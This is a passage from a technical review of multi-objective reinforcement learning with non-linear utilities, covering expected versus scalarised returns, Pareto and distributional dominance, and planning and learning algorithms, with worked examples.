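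By the same arithmetic, though, the ESR and SER results probably differ because of the algorithms rather than the criteria. At 406, each worker scores about 0.47, or 1.40 for all three. If worker 3 does task 1 every day, worker 1 does task 2 and worker 2 does task 3, their scores are about 0, 0.99 and 1.00, or 1.98 in total. The noise is too small to close that gap, so sacrificing worker 3 is better under ESR as well as SER. The ESR algorithm apparently settled on a schedule that is not the best under ESR.

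The combined method has a similar problem. Without noise, keeping every worker on the matching task scores about 10.9 on the product of the three utilities, and the sacrifice scores about 7.9. The evolution strategy seems to have missed the better schedule.

Three random seeds per method would be too few to detect such failures from the spread of the results, and Mertens and colleagues call the experiment an illustrative proof of concept. The experiment doesn't establish which schedule is optimal under each criterion. Their broader argument still holds because the radiotherapy example doesn't depend on the experiment.

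One worker is sacrificed because of the formula, not the timescales. Once a worker is far above the threshold, further exposure barely lowers the formula's value, so the other two workers' gains outweigh the loss. The even schedule would score higher if utility were the lowest of the three monthly scores.

### Is a single reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) states that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk-averse and risk-seeking utilities, and it treats multi-objective learning as a special case of maximising one reward. The paper proposes more broadly that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising one reward in a rich environment. For example, a squirrel needs perception, memory and planning to minimise hunger. The program AlphaZero learned to balance influence against territory in the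 game of Go, although its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the special case is the other way round, because a single reward is a vector of length one. They made four main objections:

- Weighted sums miss policies in the dents of a Pareto front, and no single number can represent a strict order of priorities.
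- An agent that sees only one number can't prepare for a change of goals.
- Animals have separate drives, and the exchange rate between food and water changes with hunger and thirst.
- Unrestricted maximisation of one reward is dangerous, and separate objectives make it easier for people to review and correct an agent's trade-offs.

The two papers' arguments partly address different claims. Silver and co-authors explicitly separate their hypothesis, which is about how abilities arise, from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is about expressing goals. AlphaZero's balanced play supports their hypothesis but has little bearing on Sutton's, because Go has a single final goal.

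The fact that animals have several drives is only weak evidence against using a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and that the state can include whatever changes their weights, such as thirst. The paper argues that the real difficulty is goals that only a randomising policy can achieve, such as foraging exactly half the time, because any single reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic.

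Skalse and Abate proved a limit on what a single reward can express when it depends only on the current state and action. If such a reward ranks all policies in the same order as a criterion based on their average returns, then some weighted sum of the original rewards also gives that order. No such reward can therefore rank policies by the smaller of two average returns, except in trivial cases where one objective's average return is never higher than the other's.

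In the three-route example, any single reward assigns one number to each route. Under SER, the user values always taking A and always taking B at 0 each, so the reward must give A and B the same number. A coin toss between them would then average the same number, but the user values the toss at 5, so no single reward can represent these preferences.

Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank every policy correctly. This is stricter than requiring it to rank one particular deterministic policy highest, which some reward can always do. They defend the stricter test by arguing that agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

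Their second theorem concerns risk. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, then the return under one is the return under the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. So no reward of this kind can make the return equal to, for example, the logarithm of the original return. This seems to contradict Silver and co-authors' remark about risk-averse utilities.

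However, Silver and co-authors allow the environment, which supplies the reward, to depend on the whole history. A designer could set the reward to zero during a run and to u(G) at the end, so that the average total reward is exactly ESR. Mertens and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Cai and co-authors that also adds information to the state and finds a single reward with the same optimal policy as ESR. A single reward is therefore enough for ESR if the agent and its reward can take the past into account. Extra memory doesn't help with SER, because the coin-toss argument still applies.

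*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective by the policy rankings each can express. Ordinary rewards are less expressive than ESR, and ESR is less expressive than SER. For example, SER, unlike ESR, can express the goal of making an outcome happen with probability at least 0.5, with no preference for higher probabilities. Under ESR, if the outcome adds any utility, every increase in its probability raises expected utility.

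SER can express everything ESR can if the designer is allowed to invent new objectives, as Subramani and co-authors assume. This is why their result is consistent with the table above, where SER treats some plans as equal that ESR separates. One new objective could count how often the agent takes A in the first round, another how often it takes B in the second, and so on for every possible transition. The averages of all these objectives determine the probabilities of whole runs, and hence the ESR score. An environment with 10 states and 5 actions could need 500 such objectives. Subramani and co-authors doubt that anyone can optimise the most expressive formalisms in general.

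The result also assumes stationary policies. An agent with memory could toss a coin to choose route A or B in the first round, then repeat that route, switch to the other, or toss again in the second. All three policies take each route half the time in each round, so these averages are identical, but the ESR scores are 0, 10 and 5 respectively.

Subramani and colleagues ask whether there is much to gain from going beyond ESR, as SER does. They show that, when only finitely many runs are possible, any ranking of probability distributions over those runs that ESR can't express must violate independence or continuity, two axioms that rational preferences satisfy in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option must not change which of the two is better.

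For a single patient, the objection is strong. If two outcomes are equally bad, tossing a coin between them doesn't help, unless an equal chance has value in itself, as some views of fairness hold. The objection is much weaker for the mining company because it cares about the total of many runs. Its preferences over those totals can satisfy independence even though SER, applied to one run at a time, appears to violate it.

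None of these theorems affects Vamplew and colleagues' point about changing goals. A designer who already knows the utility function can often build it into a single reward. If training starts before anyone knows the utility function, the agent needs a separate number for each objective, because a total of 8 could come from (8, 0) or (4, 4), which are worth 0 and 4 to the user who wants balance.

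## What does Pareto optimality mean when utility is not linear?

An agent that values each objective separately needs a rule for which policies to keep until it knows its user's preferences. The usual rule is to discard a policy if another policy's value vector dominates its own. This is safe under SER for almost any sensible utility function, but under ESR it can discard the policy that the user would have liked best.

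### Where the usual rule is safe

Suppose that utility strictly increases in every objective and that the user cares about averages. Every optimal policy is then Pareto-optimal, and Luo and Pappas give a short proof:

1. Suppose that a policy π is optimal for the user but not Pareto-optimal.
2. Some other policy π′ then has a value vector that is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one.
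3. Because utility strictly increases, π′ has a higher utility than π. So π was not optimal after all.

The proof holds whether the utility function is concave, convex or S-shaped. It also holds for any set of permitted policies, as long as the agent compares only policies in that set. For example, an agent that may not randomise compares only the three routes, none of which dominates another.

Luo and Pappas also show that with K objectives, some mixture of at most K deterministic policies is optimal. The Pareto front lies on the surface of a polytope in K dimensions, so each of its flat faces has at most K − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point on a face with d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of its corners, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. The coin toss between A and B is such a mixture for two objectives. With five objectives, five deterministic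 policies are enough even if the problem has millions of them, but the theorem doesn't determine which five to mix or in what proportions.

The smaller of two numbers is not a strictly increasing utility, because raising only the larger number leaves the utility unchanged. Suppose a fourth route, D, yields (4, 9), and the agent has to choose between C and D. D dominates C, but both are worth 4 to the user, so C is optimal without being Pareto-optimal.

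For utilities that only weakly increase, the guarantee is only that at least one optimal policy is on the front, as long as an optimal policy exists and the set of achievable value vectors is closed and bounded. Any policy that dominates an optimal one is worth at least as much, so it is optimal too. An agent that keeps the whole front therefore still has an optimal policy, but an agent that trains directly on the minimum may settle on C and waste five parcels.

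A common remedy is to add a small multiple of the sum. If utility is the minimum plus 0.01 times the sum, C scores 4.08 and D scores 4.13. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a version of the Chebyshev rule with such a term. Adding this term slightly changes the user's preferences, though. A route that yields (3.9, 20) would now score 4.139 and beat D, although its minimum is lower.

### Where the rule fails

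Now suppose that the user cares about each day's parcels. A policy that takes route C with probability q is worth 4q under ESR, so the best policy always takes C. But if the agent may randomise, the coin toss dominates C on averages. The Pareto front then consists of A, B and their mixtures, so the usual rule discards C and keeps only policies that are worth 0 to this user.

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient with the same problem. The patient wants a treatment that balances effectiveness and comfort, so utility is the product of the two scores. One treatment yields either (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the other always yields (0.45, 0.45). The first treatment's average scores, (0.5, 0.5), dominate the second's, but its expected utility is 0, compared with 0.2025 for the second.

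The proof above fails under ESR because it assumes that a policy's average returns determine its utility. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, 2022) concludes that an agent has to store the distribution of each policy's returns. Once the user's utility function is known, the agent can apply it to every possible outcome and then average the results.

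### Comparing whole distributions

An agent that stores distributions needs a new way to decide which ones to discard. With a single objective, economists have long used first-order stochastic dominance. Policy X dominates policy Y in this sense if, for every threshold z, X is at least as likely as Y to exceed z. In terms of the cumulative distribution function F(z), the probability of getting z or less, this means that F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) everywhere. Everyone with an increasing utility function then likes X at least as much as Y, because

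E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] = ∫ u′(z) (F_Y(z) − F_X(z)) dz,

and neither factor in the integral is ever negative. In the earlier choice between a sure 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing, neither option dominates. The sure 5 is more likely to exceed 4, and the gamble is more likely to exceed 6. The agent keeps both, which is right, since cautious and adventurous users will choose differently.

*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) extends this idea to several objectives. For two objectives, F(v₁, v₂) is the probability that the first return is at most v₁ and the second is at most v₂. X ESR-dominates Y if F_X is never higher than F_Y and is lower for at least one pair of thresholds. The ESR set consists of the policies that no other policy ESR-dominates.

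The table gives these probabilities for route C, for the coin toss between A and B, and for an all-or-nothing gamble with an even chance of (10, 10) or (0, 0):

| Thresholds (v₁, v₂) | Route C | Coin toss between A and B | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| (4, 4) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| (10, 0) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| (0, 10) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| (10, 10) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lower values are better. The coin toss does better than C at (4, 4) but worse at (10, 0), so neither dominates the other and C correctly stays in the set.

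Hayes and colleagues apply the method to an invented choice between five vaccines, each with known probabilities of different safety and effectiveness scores. The ESR set contains two of them. The first averages 3.7 for safety and 1.85 for effectiveness, and the second averages 3.8 and 3.5, so comparing averages would rule out the first. But the first never scores below 2 for safety, whereas the second has a 20% chance of scoring 1. A traveller who can't risk severe side effects therefore has good reason to choose the first.

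### A gap in the guarantee

In the same table, the coin toss's values are never higher than the all-or-nothing gamble's and are sometimes lower, so the coin toss ESR-dominates the gamble, and the gamble drops out of the set. This is a problem for the user who wants the smaller number to be large, because for that user the coin toss is worth 0 and the gamble is worth 5 on average.

This can happen because the theorem behind ESR dominance has a condition. For two objectives, Hayes and colleagues assume that

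∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ ≤ 0,

which means that having more of one objective never makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. This may be true of two sources of income. It is false of fish and firewood, where more wood makes another fish more useful.

Röpke and colleagues call users who meet the condition multivariate risk-averse. Such users prefer an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) to an even chance of (0, 0) or (10, 10), because they want to avoid the worst outcome on both objectives at once. Users who need both objectives together prefer the second gamble. When utility is the product of the two scores, the derivative above equals 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover the patient in Röpke and colleagues' example. The sure treatment still survives there, for the same reason that C survives in the table, but the theorem doesn't ensure this in general.

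Hayes and colleagues also give a second test, which compares how likely each policy is to yield a vector that dominates v. They treat the two tests as interchangeable, but the tests can disagree. At v = (5, 5), the coin toss has no chance of beating both thresholds and the all-or-nothing gamble has an even chance, so on this test the coin toss doesn't dominate the gamble. The second test suits the user who wants balance. If the scores can't be negative, the expected value of the smaller number is

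E[min(X₁, X₂)] = ∫₀^∞ P(X₁ > t and X₂ > t) dt,

so a policy that is at least as likely to beat every pair of thresholds is also at least as good for this user.

Neither test is safe for every increasing utility function. Hayes and colleagues start from a stricter definition that is safe for all of them. It requires that, for every increasing utility function, X be at least as likely as Y to exceed every level of utility. They replace it with the two simpler tests because an agent can't check every possible utility function. Designers who use these tests therefore need to know at least whether the user's objectives substitute for each other or work together.

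### How many policies remain

Röpke and colleagues strengthen the requirements for dominance. X distributionally dominates Y if F_X is never higher than F_Y and X also strictly first-order stochastically dominates Y on at least one objective taken alone. The distributional undominated set (DUS) contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates.

The DUS includes the entire Pareto front. If X distributionally dominates Y, then X is at least as likely as Y to exceed any threshold on each objective, and more likely to exceed some threshold on at least one. X's averages are therefore at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one, so X also Pareto-dominates Y. It follows that no policy on the Pareto front is distributionally dominated, so all of them are in the DUS. The DUS therefore contains optimal policies for users with strictly increasing utilities under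 SER, as well as for multivariate risk-averse users under ESR.

The DUS can still exclude a policy that a user who wants balance would prefer. In the table, the coin toss and the all-or-nothing gamble have identical chances on each separate objective, so both stay in the DUS. But if route B yielded (0, 11) instead of (0, 10), the coin toss would distributionally dominate the gamble, and the gamble would drop out even though the coin toss is still worth 0 to this user.

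For ESR alone, the agent can discard more policies. The convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) leaves out any policy Y that a random mixture of other policies distributionally dominates. A mixture's expected utility is the average of its members' expected utilities, so if the mixture is better than Y for some user, at least one member is also better than Y for that user. Different users may prefer different members, but no user needs Y. This again holds only for multivariate risk-averse users.

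Röpke and colleagues measured the sizes of these sets on randomly generated problems with two objectives, using five problems of each size:

| States, actions, steps | Policies in the DUS | Share in the CDUS | Share on the Pareto front | Share optimal for a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 3 | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% |
| 10, 3, 5 | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| 15, 4, 7 | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% |

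In the largest problems, a user who cares about averages would choose from about 20 policies, and one who cares about single runs from more than 300. The true sets may be larger, because the learning algorithm merged similar distributions whenever one of its stored sets grew beyond 10 to 20 entries. These problems are tiny, yet the largest took an average of 17 hours each. Random problems lack the structure of real ones, so the percentages may not hold for real problems, but several hundred distributions are too many for a person to read through.

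### Optimal from which starting state?

A policy's value vector depends on the starting state, so a definition of Pareto optimality must specify which starting states it considers. Lu and colleagues distinguish three definitions that earlier work often conflated. A policy is single-state efficient if no other policy dominates its value vector from one given state. It is efficient for a distribution of starting states if no other policy dominates its average value vector over that distribution. It is aggregate efficient if no other policy does at least as well on every objective from every state and better on at least one objective from at least one state.

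Their earlier example with two states shows the difference. The agent chooses between (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state and between (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second, with a discount factor of 0.5. Compare a policy that tosses a fair coin in both states with one that picks (1, 5) on 60% of visits to the first state and always picks (10, 1) in the second:

| Policy | Value from the first state | Value from the second state |
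|---|---|---|
| Fair coin in both states | (8.25, 5.25) | (12.75, 3.75) |
| 60% (1, 5), always (10, 1) | (8.9, 5.6) | (16.3, 3.2) |

From the first state, the change improves both objectives, so the fair-coin policy is not single-state efficient. From the second state, the change lowers the second objective from 3.75 to 3.2. Lu and colleagues show that no change is an improvement from both states at once, so the fair-coin policy is aggregate efficient.

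Discounting causes this conflict. An action taken in one state affects the value from that state more than the value from the other, because its effect on the other arrives later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the starting state matters less, and some changes to the fair-coin policy improve both objectives from both states. As the discount factor approaches 1, aggregate efficiency approaches single-state efficiency.

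Aggregate efficiency is therefore a weak standard. With two objectives and 100 states, a policy passes if every alternative lowers even one of 200 numbers. Single-state efficiency is stricter and, perhaps surprisingly, doesn't depend on which state one picks. Lu and colleagues prove that if the agent can always get from any state to any other, the same policies are efficient from every starting state and for every distribution of starting states. The reason is that an efficient policy maximises some weighted sum, and in an ordinary MDP of this kind a policy that is optimal from one state is optimal from all of them. (Weights of zero need some extra care.)

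The set of efficient policies stays the same, but the user's favourite in that set can change with the starting state. Suppose again that utility is the smaller of the two values. The policy that is best from the first state yields (7.25, 7.25) there, but it yields (15.75, 3.75) from the second state, for a utility of 3.75. A policy that always picks (1, 5) and (5, 2) yields (8, 5.5) from the second state, for a utility of 5.5.

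Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues show that this can happen within a single run, even with a smooth and strictly increasing utility. In their example, the agent first receives (1, 0), whatever it does, and then chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1). The utility of a total (x, y) is √(x² + 1) + y/20. At the start, the plan to choose (3, 1) is slightly better, with a utility of 4.17 against 4.16. After the first step, an agent that counts only future rewards prefers (2, 20), at 3.24 against 3.21, so it would abandon its plan. No policy, even a randomised one, is optimal from both states. In this example, the conflict disappears if the agent remembers the (1, 0) it has already received and compares totals.

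### Does a best policy always exist?

The proof at the start of this section shows that an optimal policy must be Pareto-optimal, but it doesn't show that an optimal policy exists. An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has one, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues found that under SER there may not be one.

In one counterexample, the agent chooses once between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If it takes the first option with probability p, its value vector is (p, 1 − p). The utility of a value vector (x, y) is 1/|x − y| if x and y differ, and 0 if they are equal. With p = 0.49 the utility is 50, and with p = 0.499 it is 500, but at p = 0.5 it drops to 0. Whatever p the agent chooses, some other p is better. The function still counts as strictly increasing on this problem, because none of the achievable vectors dominates another.

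A more ordinary requirement can have the same effect as this contrived-looking utility. Suppose that the second customer must get strictly more than 3 parcels on average, and that the first should get as many as possible after that. Taking A with probability 0.69 meets the requirement and 0.699 is better, but 0.7 fails, so no policy is best. If the second customer instead needs at least 3 parcels, taking A with probability 0.7 is optimal and yields (7, 3).

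Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove two positive results for MOMDPs with finitely many states and actions:

- If utility is continuous, then for every starting state there is an optimal stationary policy. The achievable value vectors form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always reaches its maximum on such a set.
- If utility is a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum plus a constant, then a single deterministic policy is optimal from every state.

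The first result covers the minimum, the product and most other utilities that people use in practice. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary, since the result also holds for the "at least 3" requirement, which makes utility jump. The second result adds little to what was already known about weighted sums, because a strictly increasing function of a weighted sum ranks value vectors in the same order as the sum.

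They also ask which preferences a utility function can express. No function fully reproduces a strict priority, such as safety before speed, so they propose a weaker condition. A utility function is quasi-representative if it has the same top choices as the user's preferences from every state, even if it ranks everything else differently. Such a function exists if the preferences are complete and transitive (someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z) and every state has a most preferred achievable value vector.

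A weighted sum can handle strict priorities if it gives the higher-priority objective a large enough weight, but how large depends on the problem. If the options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then 10x + y correctly picks (1, 1). Between (1, 0) and (0.95, 1), the same function gives scores of 10 and 10.5, so it picks the second, less safe option. Choosing (1, 0) here requires a weight above 20 on x.

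The general existence proof is less useful to a designer. It constructs the function by giving positive numbers to the best value vectors and 0 to everything else, so the designer has to know the best policies before writing the function down. The function would also give a learning agent no guidance, because all imperfect policies score the same. The proof also excludes people whose preferences are incomplete, such as a passenger who can't rank a faster drive against a safer one.

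### Which point on the front?

Pareto optimality doesn't determine which policy the agent should choose, and a Pareto-optimal policy can be worse for a user than a dominated one. Under SER, always taking A is Pareto-optimal but has a utility of 0 for the user who wants balance. Always taking C is better for this user, although the coin toss dominates it. Dominance guarantees only that the coin toss is at least as good as always taking C, and other policies on the front may be much worse.

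The front also becomes less selective as the number of objectives grows. If an agent has 100 policies whose scores are random and independent, on average about 5 are undominated with two objectives, 14 with three and 28 with four, and the number approaches 100 as more objectives are added.

Choosing a policy therefore requires more information than the MOMDP contains. If utility is the smaller of the two averages, the best mixture of A and B is (5, 5). If the first customer needs twice as many parcels as the second, so that utility is the smaller of x/2 and y, the best mixture is about (6.7, 3.3). Both points are Pareto-optimal. Hayes leaves the choice to the user, and argues that seeing whole distributions lets people rule out a policy with too high a chance of a bad outcome, a risk that averages would hide. When the two numbers stand for two people's interests, the choice is also a question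 of fairness.

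## How can a policy be learned for a non-linear utility that is known?

Even if the user supplies an exact utility function, standard reinforcement learning algorithms can't simply maximise it. Most of them rely on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state s as

V(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′)],

where r is the reward for taking action a and s′ is the state that follows. The equation lets an agent work backwards. Once it knows what the next states are worth, it can choose an action without looking at anything that happened earlier, because past rewards add the same amount to every option.

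With a non-linear utility, past rewards can change which option is best. If R⁻ is the reward collected so far and R⁺ the reward still to come, then, as Roijers and colleagues put it in their paper on the expected utility of the return, in general

max E[u(R⁻ + R⁺)] ≠ u(R⁻) + max E[u(R⁺)].

Suppose the agent first receives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, then chooses one of the three routes. Utility is the smaller of the two totals, calculated separately for each run (ESR).

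| Choice in round two | Utility after (10, 0) | Utility after (0, 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Always B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B after (10, 0), A after (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that sees its accrued reward always reaches 10. An agent that doesn't see it gets at most 5, because randomising only averages the first three rows. An agent that applies the utility function only to future rewards does worst. It picks C because C is worth 4 by itself, while A and B are each worth 0.

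### Adding the past to the state

The repair is to treat the accrued reward and the time left as part of the state. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) proved that this is enough for ESR. Let T be the total number of steps, t the number left and R the accrued reward. The value at the end of a run is V(s, R, 0) = u(R), and before that

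V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

This is also a Bellman equation, but it applies the utility function only once, to the final total. With one step left and (10, 0) already collected, the agent compares u(20, 0) = 0, u(10, 10) = 10 and u(14, 4) = 4, and chooses B. It needs to know how much time is left because that limits how much more it can collect. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) likewise adds the accrued reward, called "stock", to the state, and studies which objectives can be optimized by a policy that depends only on the state and the stock.

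Remembering the total reward makes the state space much larger. If each step yields 0 or 1 on each objective, after 100 steps there are about 10,000 possible totals for two objectives and 10 billion for five, and the agent may need a separate decision for each total in each original state. Remembering the whole history would enlarge the state space far more, since even 10 states and 20 steps allow up to 10²⁰ sequences of states.

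Some of this computational difficulty is unavoidable. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Peng and Fain (2022) showed that even approximately maximising expected Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the returns, is computationally intractable in problems small enough to write out as a table. The positive results avoid this intractability by fixing the number of objectives and assuming a smooth utility.

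### Planning on a grid

Discounted rewards rarely add up to round numbers, so the agent could face a new total on almost every run. Peng and colleagues' algorithm, reward-aware value iteration (RAVI), rounds the totals:

1. Lay a grid over all possible totals, with spacing α on each objective.
2. Compute the utility of every grid point. These are the values with no steps left.
3. For one step left, then two, and so on up to T, find the best action for every combination of state and grid point. After each action, round the new total down to the grid.

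The guarantee requires that small changes in the totals cause only small changes in utility. For any error ε, there must be a distance δ such that two totals less than δ apart, summed over the objectives, differ in utility by less than ε. Each step rounds each of the d objectives down by less than α, so rounding removes less than Tdα over a run of T steps. Setting α = δ/(Td) keeps this total below δ, so the policy's expected utility is within ε of the best. The guarantee doesn't cover a utility that jumps, such as a requirement of at least 3 parcels, because rounding 3 down to 2.99 could change the utility completely.

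The running time is proportional to

|S|²|A|(dT²/δ)^d,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. (The loop over time steps adds a factor of up to T, which the published bound leaves out.) Computer scientists call such a running time pseudopolynomial when d is fixed, because it is a polynomial in the sizes of numbers such as T and 1/δ as well as in the numbers of states and actions. It is exponential in the number of objectives.

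The guarantee requires a lot of computation even for two objectives. If utility is the smaller of the two totals, δ equals ε. With 100 steps, rewards of at most 1 and an acceptable error of 1, the grid needs a spacing of 1/200 and has 400 million points for every state. Peng and colleagues used a spacing of 1 in their experiments and ran the calculations in parallel on a graphics processor, which made them about 560 times faster.

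In the main experiment, a taxi on a 15 × 15 grid serves several queues of passengers, and each queue is one objective. With Nash welfare as the utility, RAVI scored 7.56 on two queues. The next-best method, which alternates between policies that each serve one queue, scored 6.41, and a weighted sum scored 0. With five queues, RAVI scored 2.31 and the next-best method 1.18.

RAVI did worse when utility was the number of deliveries to the worst-served queue. With two queues it scored 3.00, while the alternating policy averaged 4.07. Exact planning would score at least as high as any other policy, so the rounding or the implementation must be at fault. RAVI's own results also show that a higher score is possible. With a similar utility that approximates the minimum, it scored 5.279, exactly the value of 5 deliveries to one queue and 6 to the other.

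RAVI also requires the transition probabilities as input. Peng and colleagues describe an extension that learns them by trying the least-used action in each unfamiliar state, and they prove a similar guarantee for this extension. Their experiments test only the planning part, in deterministic environments.

### Learning from whole runs

Policy gradient methods avoid the Bellman equation. The agent completes a run, looks at the result and makes the actions that led to good results more likely. The ordinary version weights each action by the return that followed it. Roijers and colleagues' expected utility policy gradient (EUPG) weights it by the utility of the whole run, including the rewards that came before the action. The agent adjusts its network to reduce

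L = −Σₜ u(Rₜ⁻ + Rₜ⁺) log π(aₜ | sₜ, Rₜ⁻, t),

where Rₜ⁻ is the reward collected before step t and Rₜ⁺ is the reward from step t onwards. In the two-round example, B earns a weight of 10 after (10, 0) and 0 after (0, 10). Because the policy takes the accrued reward as an input, it can learn to choose B in the first case only.

The accrued reward appears twice in this formula, inside the utility function and as an input to the policy. Roijers and colleagues tested whether both are necessary by removing each in turn and averaging the results over 16 training runs. In the fish-and-wood problem, where each attempt to fish succeeds with probability 0.1, the policy input mattered more, and policies that were given the number of fish already caught did much better. Leaving past rewards out of the utility function made learning slightly faster at first, but the agent soon stopped improving and EUPG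 overtook it.

On a random problem with 100 states and four objectives, the pattern reversed. Including past rewards in the utility function was essential, while the extra input made little difference to the final result and slightly slowed learning. Roijers and colleagues explain that the agent keeps returning to the same states and the rewards are highly random, so it has less reason to act differently after a particular history.

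EUPG's main weakness is that it wastes data. After each policy update, the agent has to collect new runs, because the old ones reflect how the previous policy behaved.

### Learning the distribution of returns

An agent can reuse old experience if it learns to predict what follows each action, but under ESR, predicting averages isn't enough. In the workshop version of their paper, Chouaki and colleagues found that a form of Q-learning designed for Nash welfare failed on a small problem where the utility is the product of two returns and the agent chooses between a sure (3, 3) and an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10).

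Chouaki and colleagues' algorithm, MO-CDQN, trains a neural network to predict the distribution of future returns for each action. The network assigns a probability to every point on a grid of possible return vectors. To choose an action, the agent adds its accrued reward to every grid point, applies the utility function, and averages the results using the predicted probabilities. The grid grows quickly with the number of objectives. At 21 values per objective, it has 441 points for two objectives and 9,261 for three.

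They state that the method converges to the best policy if γK < 1, where γ is the discount factor and K is the most that utility can change per unit of change in the returns. If utility is the smaller of two returns, K is 1, so any γ below 1 qualifies. But in one of their tests, utility is the product of three returns that can each reach 4. K is then 16, so γ would have to be below 0.0625.

The theorem behind this guarantee is also false as printed. It implies that if two futures have the same utility, they still have the same utility after the agent first receives some reward. Suppose that utility is the smaller of the two returns, γ is 0.9, and the two futures have certain returns of (1, 1) and (1, 5). Both have a utility of 1. If the agent first receives (4, 0), the total returns are (4.9, 0.9) and (4.9, 4.5), with utilities of 0.9 and 4.5. The ordinary Bellman equation fails for the same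 reason. Convergence is difficult to prove even with a single objective. *One-Step Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that updating return distributions while improving the policy doesn't always bring two estimates closer together, and may have no stable end point.

The design also has a gap, because the network's predictions depend on the state but not on the accrued reward, although the agent's later choices depend on both. Suppose that, after the chance round, the agent can either take a sure (7, 7) and stop, or wait one step and then choose a route. If it has accrued (10, 0), waiting is worth 10, because it can then take B. But agents that have accrued (0, 10) wait in the same state and then take A, so the network predicts (10, 0) and (0, 10) with equal probability. Waiting therefore appears to be worth only 5, and the agent takes (7, 7), for a utility of 7 instead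 of 10. Giving the network the accrued reward as an input would solve this.

MO-CDQN nevertheless did well in experiments against EUPG and MOCAC, an earlier method that also predicts return distributions. In Fruit Tree Navigation, an agent walks down a branching tree to one of many rewards. With the smaller of two returns as the utility and 100,000 training steps for each method, the median scores were 4.11 for MO-CDQN, 3.07 for EUPG and 2.04 for MOCAC. This result doesn't test memory, because the whole reward arrives at the end and the accrued reward is zero at every choice. In a task where a car must climb a hill, MO-CDQN reached the top in under 110 steps, while the other two methods needed more than 160 even with twice the training.

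### Why step-by-step learning fails for averages

When the user cares about averages (SER), remembering the past isn't enough. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) shows this with a spaceship that delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. Each trip can fail, which ends the run.

| Action | Outward trip: success, mean time | Return trip: success, mean time |
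|---|---|---|
| Indirect route | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct route | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The user wants the shortest average time, provided that at least 88% of missions succeed. The agent keeps separate estimates of success rate and time for each action. In each state it discards the actions whose estimated success rate is below 88%, then takes the remaining action with the shortest estimated time.

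For the return trip, the agent rules out the teleporter and prefers the direct route to the indirect one. Given that choice, it has three possible plans:

- Indirect out, direct back: 90% success, mean time 19.9.
- Direct out, direct back: 81% success, mean time 12.61.
- Teleport out, direct back: 76.5% success, mean time 6.715.

Only the first plan meets the requirement, so the agent chooses it. But going out directly and returning indirectly also succeeds 90% of the time and has an average time of only 14.5. The agent has therefore learned a dominated policy, and more training won't fix this.

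The 88% requirement applies to all missions together, but the agent applies it separately in each state. If the ship flies out directly, 10% of missions fail on the way out, so the return trip must succeed at least 97.8% of the time. An agent at the second planet can't work this out from its accrued reward, which covers only the current run. Under SER, unlike ESR, the right choice in a state depends on what happens in runs that never reach it.

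Switching to ESR would remove the technical problem, but the agent would then try to make every mission succeed and take the indirect route both ways, for a time of 22. Vamplew and colleagues point out that randomising between policies works better. If the ship always returns indirectly, but teleports out on 65% of missions and goes out indirectly on the rest, it succeeds on 90.25% of missions with a mean time of 13.225. This beats the best deterministic policy on both objectives. But some users need consistent behaviour, so a method for finding good deterministic policies would still be useful. *Deterministic Pareto-Optimal Policy Synthesis for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Joshi, Lauffer and Seshia, 2026) proposes a modified Bellman update that takes the user's preference as an input.

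### Optimising the whole policy at once

The alternative is to choose the actions in all states together. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization*, Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022) do this for concave utilities of long-run average rewards. They use the occupancy measure x(s, a), here the long-run share of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The average reward on objective k is Σ rₖ(s, a)x(s, a), so the problem is to maximise

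f(Σ r₁(s, a)x(s, a), …, Σ r_K(s, a)x(s, a))

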